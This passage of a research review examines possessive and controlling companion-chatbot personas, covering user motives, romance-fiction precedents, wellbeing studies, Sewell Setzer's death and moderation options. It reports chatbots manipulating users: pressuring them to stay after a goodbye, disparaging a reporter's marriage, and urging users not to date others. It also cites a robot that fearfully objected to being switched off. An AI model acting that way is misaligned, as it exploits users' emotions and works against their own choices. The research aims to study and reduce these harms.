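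Researchers could then give the same four texts to a famous possessive character, such as Yuno Gasai, with the job and age adjusted. If the plain Yuno is much more controlling than the plain Adrian, her name causes most of her controlling behavior. Repeating the tests with several models, and on a live service with private characters, would show how much the results depend on the product.

The user's messages also have to be the same for both versions. A script could have her mention a male friend, refuse a request, say she is going out and then say goodbye, with ordinary conversation in between. She should do these things early in some chats and after 40 messages in others, because a persona may lose influence as a conversation gets longer. If the plain Adrian were controlling in 10% of chats and the jealous one in 20%, the researchers would need about 200 chats with each version to have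 an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Much of the method for testing this already exists. *CompanionSafe* (2026) gives one model a card with a character's name, description and personality, has another model play the user, and uses a judge to label the whole dialogue safe or unsafe. A single label would be too crude for the Adrian persona. The judge would need to record monitoring, isolation, threats and orders separately, without seeing which version of the persona the model had received.

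That judge should probably be a person. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit, with labels that included control and manipulation. The models could be good at spotting explicit harm but had more trouble with implied harm, so they might miss a line like "Who were you with?"

Scripted users are also limited, because they never laugh at Adrian, flirt back or get bored. For *Beyond Her* (2026), researchers built a role-play site modelled on Character.AI. Participants chat with ready-made characters and report their mood with an emoji every five minutes. On a similar site, researchers could tell adults that some characters may be controlling, randomly assign them to the plain or the jealous Adrian, and let them talk to him however they liked.

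## Why people write and choose these characters

A Reddit user built a companion character with the trait "possessive" and was alarmed when he wouldn't let them leave his house. The user suspected that the word had caused this and asked how to make him "healthily possessive" instead. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) quotes the post from a collection of 3,292 posts describing romances with AI.

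This creator wanted possessiveness as part of a love story, but not captivity. People who aren't worried about these characters would say that most creators and users are like this, and that they know they are dealing with fiction and enjoy it.

### What users say they want

In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues analysed, some Character.AI users said they wanted affection that they had never had, such as "being loved or taken care of by a significant other". (The researchers reworded quotations so that nobody could use them to find the posters.) Others came to write. One enjoyed not knowing exactly what the characters would say, and another used the site to get past writer's block.

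One user acted out situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, because with AI "I can't get hurt or hurt anyone else". They called this an important part of their recovery. Someone who had lived with a jealous partner might use Adrian to practice answering "Who were you with?" with "None of your business" until it came easily. The user didn't describe the situations, so this kind of practice is only a possible reason to choose a controlling character.

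The many complaints that the bots weren't sexual enough suggest that a lot of users seek out the erotic side of these characters, but this doesn't mean they also want more jealousy. None of the users Kieserman and colleagues quote explains why they chose a possessive character over a pleasant one. The sample also leans towards people who worry about their use, since the researchers gathered 830 posts specifically about "addiction" to the site.

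Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, counted motives in 22,374 discussions from the main Character.AI forum on Reddit. They developed a list of motives by reading a sample, then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, label the rest:

| Motive | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social fulfilment | Romance, friendship or family that users may lack offline | 2,997 | 35.8% |
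| Emotional regulation | Seeking support and expressing difficult feelings | 2,387 | 28.6% |
| Immersive fanwork | Taking part in an existing fictional world | 1,701 | 20.3% |
| Creative utility | Practising writing, developing plots and characters | 1,696 | 20.3% |
| Violence play | Acting out combative or abusive scenes to feel powerful | 1,254 | 15.0% |

The percentages are based on about 8,360 posts and add up to 120% because one post can express several motives. The counts are probably too high, because in a test on 400 posts the model recorded 134 motives and the researchers recorded 86.

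The table's categories overlap in practice, so it may not contradict the idea that people mainly come for fiction, even though company and comfort are both more common motives than fanwork or writing. For example, one post under social fulfilment is from a user with a pirate husband, a Viking husband and two vampire husbands. This user may well want affection, but surely also knows that the characters are fictional.

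Ma and colleagues give an example of violence play, which sounds closest to the controlling personas. A character towers over the user, smirks and calls her "little lady", and she defeats him by turning his blood into dishwasher liquid. Some people may therefore choose a menacing character because they enjoy defeating him. One example can't show how many of the 1,254 posts are like this and how many are from people who would rather lose.

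Another user's character kept drifting from the plot and becoming friendly. To keep him hostile, the user wrote a summary every four messages as a reminder that "you're not supposed to be nice to me rn". This user clearly wanted an unkind character and knew that he was a piece of writing they had to keep correcting.

### Where the plots come from

The male character who is cold to everyone but one woman is much older than chatbots. Milena Popova's *Rewriting the Romance* (2018) reviews scholarship on this character. In Janice Radway's account of the ideal romance novel, the hero begins cold and cruel and ends up tender. Radway argued that he changes less than he seems to. Mostly, the heroine decides that his earlier cruelty came from love, and the reader learns to see it the same way.

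In one short Character.AI persona, the man is "abusive and doesn't love you" and hates the user for some reason, but then "you suddenly found a way to make him fall in love with you". The creator doesn't say what that way is, so the user has to invent it. Lee and Joseph found a similar situation in greetings about distant boyfriends, where the user has to win the love of a toxic partner.

Catherine Roach, another scholar Popova discusses, adds that the "alpha hero" never becomes safe in general. Even at the end of the book, he is safe for the heroine only because he loves her. Adrian's "Cold to everyone but you" describes the same kind of man, but his creator starts where the novel ends, when the user is already the exception.

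Arranged marriage personas resemble the marriage-of-convenience novel, in which the courtship happens after the wedding. The setup is useful to a writer because the couple have to live together before they like each other. The woman often has to soften the man. In Georgette Heyer's *A Civil Contract*, for instance, Jenny wins over her husband partly by running his households well.

Captor personas have a precedent in *Beauty and the Beast*. Kieserman and colleagues suspect that the kidnapping theme comes from romantic novels that retell stories of this kind, such as *A Court of Thorns and Roses*. Dark romance is a harsher subgenre in which the hero is often the main danger to the heroine. *Happily Ever After?/Happily Ever After!* (2026) examines two examples. In Amelia Wilde's *Beast* trilogy, a man imprisons a woman as part of his revenge on her family, while in Sam Mariano's *Descent*,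 a man keeps a woman captive simply because he wants to. Both men rape the heroine, and both stories end happily by the genre's standards, one with an engagement and the other with a marriage and a child.

The word "dark" on a book's cover is a warning about the content and a signal to treat it as fantasy. It also attracts readers, and fans can buy merchandise that reads "I use trigger warnings as a check list".

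A mafia setting, which Kieserman and colleagues call increasingly common in romance, lets a creator combine these plots. The hero is dangerous to everyone else, and his enemies give the heroine a reason to stay.

The possessive mafia boss is a standard love interest, so a creator can write one without any special interest in abuse. Because users already recognise him, a short description in a small text box is enough. The model has probably learned the same conventions. One user in Ma and colleagues' data specified that a character was 5'3" and shorter than they were, but the character still claimed to tower over them.

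### Whether these plots teach people to accept abuse

These plots may still be harmful despite their long history in fiction, and scholars disagree about how they affect readers. In *Love Hurts?*, Megan Maas and Amy Bonomi (2021) call one common version the "virgin-beast trope" and examine it in the films *Beauty and the Beast*, *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. They used a checklist called the Abuse Litmus Test to identify relationship abuse in them. According to Editing Research, a Brigham Young University website, Maas and Bonomi want writers and publishers to promote stories whose couples "share equal power and control".

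The website's own summary goes further, predicting that if publishers released fewer such romances, fewer people would be "brainwashed into tolerating and submitting to abuse". Showing that anybody learned to tolerate abuse would take a study of viewers, since an analysis of three films can show only that the films contain it. Pamela Regis, a defender of the romance novel, points out that readers are free to skip, disbelieve or dislike what they read.

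Popova found a more hopeful use of unequal couples in fan fiction about Thor and Loki, who are raised as brothers in the Marvel films. In these stories they grow up apart and enter an arranged marriage. Popova analysed two of them in depth. In one, Loki has to leave home to marry Thor and secure peace between their peoples, and in the other, Thor has to leave.

Popova argues that the stories present sex within such a marriage as potentially coercive, because one partner has less status and may depend on the other. In traditional romance, the heroine does most of the "emotion work", which means managing one's own feelings and looking after somebody else's. Fan fiction writers divide this work differently, which lets them explore how consent could be meaningful between unequal people.

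Popova, who has read and written fan fiction for decades, chose two popular stories from about 180 with the same couple and plot. They show that a writer can use inequality to think about consent, but not how often writers do. A Character.AI greeting usually establishes only that the husband has more power. The user and the model then write what he does with it, so the same greeting could lead to a story that examines consent or one that doesn't.

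In a doctoral thesis, *Slight dub-con but they both wanted it hardcore* (2018), Popova argues that people in the fan-fiction community apply what they learn about consent to their own lives. ("Dub-con" is short for dubious consent.) This is encouraging, but it weakens the defence that fiction doesn't affect readers' lives. If people can learn from stories that consent matters, they can presumably also learn that jealousy proves love. *Happily Ever After?/Happily Ever After!* notes that romance readers sometimes discuss which parts of a novel they would like to experience in real life.

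### Readers of *Fifty Shades*

Bonomi had earlier surveyed readers about *Fifty Shades of Grey* and its sequels, whose main couple would fit easily on Character.AI. *Fifty Shades of Unsaid*, a study of women's attitudes to sexual morality, describes Christian Grey as a 28-year-old millionaire and Anastasia Steele as a 22-year-old graduate who agrees to sign a contract making him dominant and her submissive.

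*Fiction or not?* (Bonomi et al., 2014) analysed an online survey of 655 women aged 18 to 24 at a large university in the American Midwest. Of these, 436 had read none of the series, 97 had read at least the first novel but not all three, and 122 had read all three. The comparisons are given as relative risks, adjusted for age and race. A relative risk of 1.25 means that if 40% of non-readers had experienced something, 50% of readers had.

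| Compared with non-readers | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| **Women who had read some of the series** | |
| A partner had shouted, yelled or sworn at them | 1.25 |
| A partner had sent unwanted calls or texts | 1.34 |
| Had fasted for 24 hours or more | 1.80 |
| Had used diet aids | 1.77 |
| **Women who had read all three novels** | |
| Binge drinking in the last month | 1.65 |
| Had used diet aids | 1.65 |
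| Had had five or more intercourse partners | 1.63 |

The abstract reports the links with abuse only for women who hadn't finished the series. If the novels led women into abusive relationships, one would expect those who had read all three to have the most abusive partners. The survey also covered physical and sexual abuse, but the abstract lists no link with either.

Bonomi and colleagues acknowledge that the survey couldn't establish whether reading the novels came first. Except for binge drinking, the results in the table concern events at any time in the women's lives, and the first novel came out in 2011. If a 23-year-old in the survey had a boyfriend who screamed at her when she was 17, the book could not have influenced that relationship. She might have read it later because Christian reminded her of him.

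A third factor could also explain the results. A woman who has dated more people has had more chances to meet a bad one, and she may also be more interested in novels about sex. Adjusting for age and race wouldn't remove differences in dating history.

Whether the reading or the problem came first matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do. Bonomi and colleagues suggest that the order may not matter, because the book might either contribute to a problem or aggravate the trauma of an existing one. But fewer such novels might mean less abuse only if the novels lead women to accept abusive partners. If abused women seek out the novels, removing them would not prevent abuse and might take away something that helps. A single survey comparing Adrian's users with everybody else would have the same difficulty showing which came first.

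### How a chat differs from a novel

Even a clear answer about novels would apply only partly to chatbots, because a character like Adrian speaks directly to the user. In *Fifty Shades*, Christian speaks to Anastasia, and the reader is free to think that she is making a mistake.

A user in Ma and colleagues' data role-played with a cheating partner who was supposed to be making amends. The character apologised, then said, "you just weren't enough for me", and the user suddenly noticed that they were crying. The user had set up this scene and knew it was role-play, but the insult hit their own insecurities, whereas a reader who cries at a novel is usually crying for the heroine. This supports those who worry about such characters, because knowing that a character is fictional evidently doesn't always protect the user.

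However, users can play an invented persona instead of themselves. One lesbian user sometimes role-plays romances with men because "I'm not my character and it's fun!" Direct address is probably riskier for people who play themselves.

A chatbot user also has to reply. Radway's reader watches the heroine soothe a difficult man, but Adrian's user has to do the emotion work herself. If she reassures him every evening that she was only with her sister, she is practising how to placate a jealous boss. She can also practise standing up to him by telling him to mind his own business, which no reader can make Anastasia do. Having to reply could therefore help either side, depending on what the user types.

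When a chatbot's memory works, it strengthens the case for concern, because the chatbot can bring up the ex-boyfriend whom the user mentioned yesterday, which a novel cannot do. In practice, the characters forget a lot, and Ma and colleagues found that the most common expectation in users' posts was that a bot should keep track of the conversation. Forgetting offers only limited protection, since a character that has forgotten a quarrel can start it again.

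The lack of an ending may matter more. Romance readers can enjoy a cruel hero partly because they know the book will end happily. Adrian's user has no such guarantee. A novelist can stop writing the hero as jealous in chapter 30, but the word "Jealous" stays in Adrian's description until his creator edits it, however much progress the user has made with him. The conversation might soften him anyway. If it doesn't, she could keep trying to tame him indefinitely.

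The best argument for not worrying about these characters is that users control the text. On Character.AI, they can swipe for a different reply, edit what the character said or delete it. Ma and colleagues describe users as directors as well as performers. Radway's heroine has to reinterpret a cruel remark as love, but a user can remove it, which she couldn't do with a real partner. If she edits a character to make him crueller, the cruelty is her choice.

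A user can leave a chat as a reader can close a book, but in tests by De Freitas and colleagues, companion apps often responded to a goodbye by pressuring the user to stay. The option to stop is also worth less to people who find it hard to stop, including some who said on Reddit that they felt addicted.

Finally, fan fiction writers post their stories where other people can comment on them, and Popova's evidence about consent comes from a community that discusses it. Kieserman and colleagues note that chats on Character.AI are private, so the benefits Popova describes may not carry over. A reader who finds a fictional husband frightening can say so in the comments and see whether others agree. Adrian's user can post a screenshot on Reddit, but within the chat she can discuss Adrian's behaviour only with the chatbot.

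## What these dynamics may do to users' wellbeing

Adrian's user might drop her friends to keep him happy, or come to expect the same jealousy from the men she dates. She might also enjoy the story and soon forget it. Researchers have proposed several ways a possessive chatbot could harm its user, but their measurements mostly cover users of companion chatbots in general.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes likely causes and harms of traits that an AI companion might have. It presents these links as hypotheses that still need testing, and it draws the traits partly from science fiction.

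The trait closest to Adrian's is what they call high attachment anxiety, a term for the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. A companion with this trait is needy, manipulates the user when she spends time with others and turns hostile when she is unavailable. The trait overlaps with the persona codebook's unhealthy attachment, but only partly, because a character can be controlling without being anxious, for example by calmly keeping the front door locked.

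Knox and colleagues suspect that the causes include jealous dialogue in the training text, companies wanting to keep people chatting, and designers wanting a character to seem to have real feelings. Some users also choose insecure, controlling characters because they admire similar ones in fiction. Giving users what they ask for isn't always good for them, and Knox and colleagues compare this to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

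The paper counts a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By this standard, a jealous chatbot that cheers up a lonely man can still harm him if a kinder one would have cheered him up more. To apply the standard to Adrian, researchers would have to compare his users with users of a non-jealous version, not only with people who don't use chatbots.

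### Jealousy and the user's other relationships

Knox and colleagues expect some users to cut back their social lives so as not to upset a jealous companion. For this to happen and do harm, four things have to be true:

1. The character reacts badly when the user mentions other people.
2. The user minds the reaction enough to want to avoid it.
3. She avoids it by seeing less of other people.
4. Seeing less of them makes her worse off.

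Chatbots do sometimes react this way. The paper quotes a Replika user whose companion said several times that he "prefers I don't date anyone else but him". In 2023, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he and his wife didn't love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's dinner.

It is less clear that a user would respond by seeing fewer people. Adrian can't check up on his user, so she can have dinner with a colleague and not mention it. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" to the chatbot still went to see him.

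*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots take the place of other people, but did not look at jealousy. (Yutong Zhang, who led this study, is not the Zhang who led the Replika research.) The study surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person. The standardised coefficient was −0.17, which means that someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use was typically 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people. More time with people went with higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of about 0.14. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between chatbots and wellbeing that runs through time with people:

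−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is a very small difference, and chatbots may not have caused it. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing, so they can't tell whether chatbots keep people from their friends or people who rarely see friends chat more. Also, 62.9% of the original participants didn't return for the second survey, largely because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use, which the researchers tried to correct for statistically.

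To show that jealousy matters, researchers would have to find that users of jealous characters see less of other people than equally heavy users of easygoing ones. Even a large drop in users' time with other people wouldn't be enough, because time spent with a kind chatbot also leaves less time for them.

### Guilt about leaving

A character can also keep a user talking without objecting to anyone else in her life. If he says he will be lonely when she leaves, she may feel responsible for him and stay longer than she meant to. This harms her only if she feels guilty even though she knows he is software, and if the extra time comes out of something she needs, such as sleep.

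Laestadius and colleagues studied emotional dependence on Replika through users' own accounts of it. Knox and colleagues cite their finding that users often felt compelled to attend to their companions' needs, whether the chatbot had expressed those needs or the user had imagined them. The study used grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of testing a prediction. They can use it to describe this feeling, but not to estimate what share of users have it.

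In a 2026 summary, *Irresponsible Counselors* reports that users experienced the bot as intimate and always present, so they felt intense loss when the company changed it or ended the relationship.

Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who suddenly realised that their companion would be alone if anything happened to them. The user worried that she might "curl up in a ball" in her virtual room forever. When they wrote this, they had avoided her for about a day because they felt too guilty to face her, but they had no plans to stop for good.

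An experiment with a small humanoid robot called Nao offers better evidence that guilt can influence people who know they are dealing with a machine. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a robot that fearfully objected to being switched off or to one that didn't. More people left the objecting robot on, and many of them gave compassion as a reason. But leaving the robot on required no sacrifice, so the experiment doesn't show whether guilt would keep a user up until two in the morning comforting Adrian when they have work the next day.

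In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who kept chatting after the chatbot's clingy goodbye did so mainly out of curiosity or anger. But they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and a sense of obligation probably takes longer to develop.

These effects can occur without a controlling persona. Replika users set up their own companions, and some feel guilty about leaving gentle ones. Describing a persona as "clingy" or "obsessive" could make the guilt stronger, but a sweet character that never complains might be just as hard to leave.

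### Learning that control means love

Adolescents may be more likely than adults to learn from a possessive character. A 14-year-old who has never dated may have less real experience to compare Adrian with than an adult who has had several relationships. If the story presents his jealousy as proof of love, she may believe it, and later see a real boyfriend's demand to know where she was as a good sign. She could also copy Adrian and start demanding to know where her boyfriend was.

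For this to happen, a lesson from a chat would have to affect how she sees real people and outweigh what she learns from her family and friends. Enjoying the story isn't enough, since people who grow up on murder mysteries rarely come to approve of murder. Jealousy may be easier to misjudge, though, because real people also describe it as love.

Knox and colleagues discuss younger users in only one sentence, which suggests that anxious companions model unhealthy relationships and could make it harder to form secure ones. They offer no measurements of this, but cite a Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. Harrison Dupré reported that, according to state attorneys general, minors hold 2.1 million of Character.AI's more than 21 million American accounts. These figures show that many young people could encounter a possessive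 character, but not how many did or what they thought of it.

The main surveys of users' wellbeing cover only adults, so they cannot show how these dynamics affect minors. Studies of romance readers cannot show this either, because they also concern adults, and they examine fixed stories rather than conversations with a chatbot.

A researcher could test the idea by showing teenagers a text message in which a boyfriend asks "Who were you with?" and asking whether it seems loving, worrying or both. If teenagers shifted towards "loving" after months of talking to possessive characters, and similar teenagers who talked to other characters didn't, that would be some evidence for the concern.

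### Distress for survivors of abuse

A character's words may remind an abuse survivor of something a former partner said. This could bring back fear, which could last after the chat ends.

Direct evidence of these effects is very limited. In Kieserman and colleagues' study, the Reddit user who posted a warning about a scene of sexual coercion said such scenes triggered them. But another user deliberately replayed painful situations with chatbots and called it part of their recovery.

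These accounts can both be true if the effect depends on who starts the scene. A user who opens a page describing a character as "jealous, possessive" can prepare for what is coming and stop when she likes, but a user who is chatting with a gentle musician when he blocks the door has had no warning. If surprise causes most of the harm, survivors may be at greater risk from characters who turn controlling unasked than from those described as controlling from the start. A study of survivors would need to record what the user expected as well as what the character did.

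### From a low position in a story to real deference

Adrian's user agrees that he is her boss in the story. She gets used to asking his permission to leave the office. Then she asks him whether she should take a real job in another city. If she follows his answer against her own judgement, the story has affected her life.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers were studying disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leading someone to less accurate beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. Language models rated the conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

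The researchers measured "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as an authority over them. Severe cases were rare, though they occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers sorted 539 moderate or severe cases by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was expert or mentor, but a fair number of users called Claude "Master" or something similar. Some of these users asked permission for routine decisions and deferred to Claude about their relationships and money.

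This is close to what one would worry about with Adrian, but the category mixes real deference with creative role-play, pet-play, and computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". The second most common role was the reverse of the one the researchers wanted: users required Claude to call *them* master.

Conversations with more authority projection more often contained signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude drafted. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't trace whether a game of master and servant affected a decision the user made weeks later. People who already doubt their own judgement may also be more likely both to defer to Claude and to regret what they did.

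Claude also differs from Adrian in who sets the hierarchy. These users chose to call an assistant "Master", while Adrian's creator makes the user Adrian's subordinate before the conversation starts. She may find it easier to dismiss a role she didn't choose. Most of the emotional attachment in the data was also to the AI itself, and a smaller share was to an invented persona.

The study gives a reason to be careful about treating user satisfaction as evidence of wellbeing. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a high rating for Adrian wouldn't show that he is good for users.

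Knox and colleagues also share the common worry that a user who gets used to giving orders to submissive characters may find equal relationships harder.

### What surveys of users have found

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. It measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

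People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than people who used them as intensively for other reasons. The difference was apparently about half a point on a seven-point scale (coefficient −0.48). More intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing (0.27). Heavy use for fun may therefore be harmless, or people who are doing well may have more fun with chatbots.

The gap was wider among people who chatted intensively or told the chatbot more about themselves when the researchers identified companionship by people's stated main reason for chatting, which was companionship for only 11.8%. When they instead used people's descriptions of the relationship, 51.0% of which contained words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", neither difference was statistically significant.

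Loneliness could explain part of the gap. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and had lower wellbeing. In a model that accounted for this, but not for how intensively people chatted, the gap was only 0.22. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the chatbots made people unhappy or unhappy people sought out the chatbots.

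Unusually, the study also includes real chats, with 4,664 sessions donated by 237 participants. The researchers found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of the sessions and "risky and dark roleplay" in 30.7%. The second category covers illicit and taboo scenarios, so it doesn't measure control. It might include a role-played bank robbery with a supportive girlfriend but probably not Adrian's questions about dinner.

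*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Its statistical model explained about half the variation in loneliness, but how much people used the chatbot didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), the size of people's social networks and problematic use were more important. Only about 12% of participants had started using a chatbot for companionship, and many more had started out of curiosity about the technology.

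Liu and colleagues sorted users into seven profiles, some of whom gained social confidence while others risked further isolation. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes one profile as "satisfied dependents", who are less lonely but score higher on problematic use. Someone can therefore depend on a chatbot and feel better for it, at least for a while. A study of Adrian would have to measure loneliness and dependence separately.

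*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed social media posts in a quasi-experiment, which compares groups without randomly assigning people to them. Companion users expressed more grief and focused more on other people. They also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. That is worrying, but posts are an imperfect guide to how people feel, since someone who finally writes about a bereavement may be getting better.

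### Self-described addiction

In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues analysed, some users described their use of Character.AI as an addiction. Several shared screenshots from phone trackers showing more than 19 hours a day on the site. Others said chatting interfered with their sleep, hobbies, schoolwork or relationships, and one had skipped classes to do it. A user who averaged almost seven hours a day had hoped for "a magic cure" and ended up lonelier.

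Users chose the word "addiction" themselves, and the posts contain no diagnoses. Some also defended their heavy use. One was grateful that the site had helped them move away from other addictions that did real damage.

A user trying to explain the appeal said that the characters "literally treated me like i've always wanted to be", which sounds like affection. A possessive character may appeal to users in a similar way because he gives them a lot of attention, but the arguments he starts may put them off. The posts don't show whether the attention or the arguments matter more.

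In 2025, *My Boyfriend is AI* examined 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Of these posts, 71.0% mentioned no harm, 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction, and 1.1% said that AI had replaced human relationships. These are shares of posts rather than users, and people posting about something else, such as an anniversary, may not mention harms they have experienced.

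*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) provides more direct evidence from users' chats with named characters, in which emotional dependence and relational harm appeared together 25 times. In one chat, Alaric, a romantic partner, told a user that it hurt to see them "remain stuck". The researchers thought that such expressions of care might reinforce the user's reliance on him. If characters can create dependence through tenderness, without jealousy, a count of possessive personas will miss many of the characters people find hardest to leave.

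### What each study recorded about the character

These studies can say something about controlling characters only if they recorded what the characters were like. Most recorded something else:

| Study | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | The topics of donated chats and how users described the relationship |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | How users described the relationship, such as "supportive companion" |
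| Liu and colleagues | How likeable, similar and predictable users found the chatbot |
| Sharma and colleagues | The role that the user gave Claude |
| Kieserman and colleagues, addiction posts | Whatever the poster chose to mention |
| Chen and Hiniker | The origin and behaviour of some users' companions |

Chen and Hiniker come closest to connecting a persona with its effects. They report that one possessive boyfriend persona came from a book and that it frightened the woman who dated it, but this is a single case.

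The surveys may also include very few people like her. In the 2026 follow-up, romantic or intimate partners made up 3.6% of the relationship descriptions. If a fifth of those partners were possessive, they would account for less than 1% of the descriptions, far too few to affect an average.

### Evidence of benefit

Some users are glad to have a chatbot, and experiments suggest that it may help them feel less lonely. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies, by Garofalo and Vecchione and by Martin and colleagues, in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a human did.

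*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a longer trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

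This is reassuring about ordinary use, within limits. With about 90 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. An average can also hide opposite effects. *The AI Amplifier Effect* argues that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a user brings to it, so some people may have improved while others got worse.

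A companion chatbot could comfort a user in the short term and still harm them in the long term. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* describes earlier research in which people turned to companions because they were lonely, but continued use could then deepen their disconnection from people offline.

Users may also misjudge what is good for them. Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), who seem to be the same people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, thought their AI relationships had done them good. One woman's companion reminded her to take her medication, and she took it more reliably. One man's companion helped him manage stress, and he stopped his medication and therapy. An interview can't establish whether he was right that he no longer needed them.

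It is hard to say how much of this benefit a possessive character would provide. When Adrian asks about the user's evening, some people may feel heard, while others may feel interrogated.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré reported that Setzer had experienced a mental breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company.

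Drawing on Roose's reporting for The New York Times, Knox and colleagues describe the chatbot as repeatedly possessive. They say Setzer became increasingly isolated from people as the relationship intensified, which is consistent with a jealous companion crowding out his other relationships. But they don't quote anything the chatbot wrote about other people in his life, so their account doesn't establish whether it asked him to give anyone up.

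Character.AI and Google settled the case without a trial in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

A verdict wouldn't have settled the scientific question either. Nobody can observe how the boy would have fared without the app, or with a character who encouraged him to see his friends. Growing depression may lead a teenager to withdraw from people and turn to a chatbot, which may then make things worse. From the outside, this can look much the same as a decline that the chatbot started. Suicide also usually has more than one cause.

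In this case, a child was able to form a sexual relationship with a character on a popular service, which is a serious failure whatever else contributed to his death. We cannot tell from this case how often possessive characters isolate people, or whether a gentler character would have been safer.

Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents from cases like this one, partly because private chats are hard to obtain. The documents show how a relationship changed over time, which a single survey cannot do. But they cover only relationships that ended in an alleged harm and a lawsuit. To find out which early signs are dangerous, researchers also need chats that began the same way but ended harmlessly, for example because the user got bored.

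### A study that could settle the question

A useful first step would be to reanalyze the thousands of Character.AI sessions that participants in the 2025 survey donated. Much of the characters' persona text is probably still public, so coders could apply Kieserman and colleagues' codebook to it and compare the wellbeing of people who mostly used possessive characters with that of people who used other characters for just as long. This would show whether the two groups differ in wellbeing, but not what caused any difference, since people who choose jealous boyfriend characters may already differ from other users.

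To find the cause, researchers could run the randomised comparison of the plain and the jealous Adrian for three months, with adults who already enjoy this kind of fiction. A third group would carry on as usual. Comparing the two Adrians would measure the effect of the jealousy, and comparing each with the third group would show whether either was better than no Adrian.

The researchers would need to measure each route to harm separately:

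| Possible harm | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Fewer relationships | Hours spent with other people, from a daily diary |
| Guilt about leaving | How long users stay after saying goodbye, and why |
| Control mistaken for love | How users judge a jealous message from a friend's partner |
| Distress | Fear or intrusive memories in the days after a chat |
| Real deference | Whether users act on Adrian's advice against their own view |

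The trial would need about 400 people in each of those groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two Adrians. If as many dropped out as in the 2026 follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit more than 2,100 people for the two groups together. They should also keep surveying people who stop chatting, because those who dislike the jealous Adrian will probably stop first, and a study of only those who remain would make that persona look better than it is.

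Ethics committees should not let researchers assign a possessive boyfriend chatbot to a 14-year-old, so the best available evidence on adolescents would come from following a large group for several years and recording which characters they use and what happens in their first real relationships. Other differences between the teenagers could still explain any link, but researchers would know whether a teenager used a possessive character before or after dating a possessive boyfriend.

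## Rules and tools that could limit controlling personas

A platform could intervene when Adrian's creator writes him, when the site lists him, when the model generates his replies, and when the user tries to leave. It could also decide who may talk to him. Most existing tools target slurs, sexual content and self-harm, so they would not block him.

### When a creator writes the persona

Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI checks persona text with a basic keyword filter for things like slurs and profanity, but they also found a character described as a "pedophile". They reported the character to the company, and it was still on the site several months later.

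Even a reliable word filter would be a poor way to detect controlling personas. "Never lets you leave the apartment" contains no word that a company could ban. If Character.AI blocked "jealous", creators would write "hates it when you talk to other men" instead, and the filter would also block a comedy about a jealous neighbour. Software that analyses the meaning of the whole persona would work better. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose players publish their own scenarios, already has an AI tool that suggests an age rating for each one.

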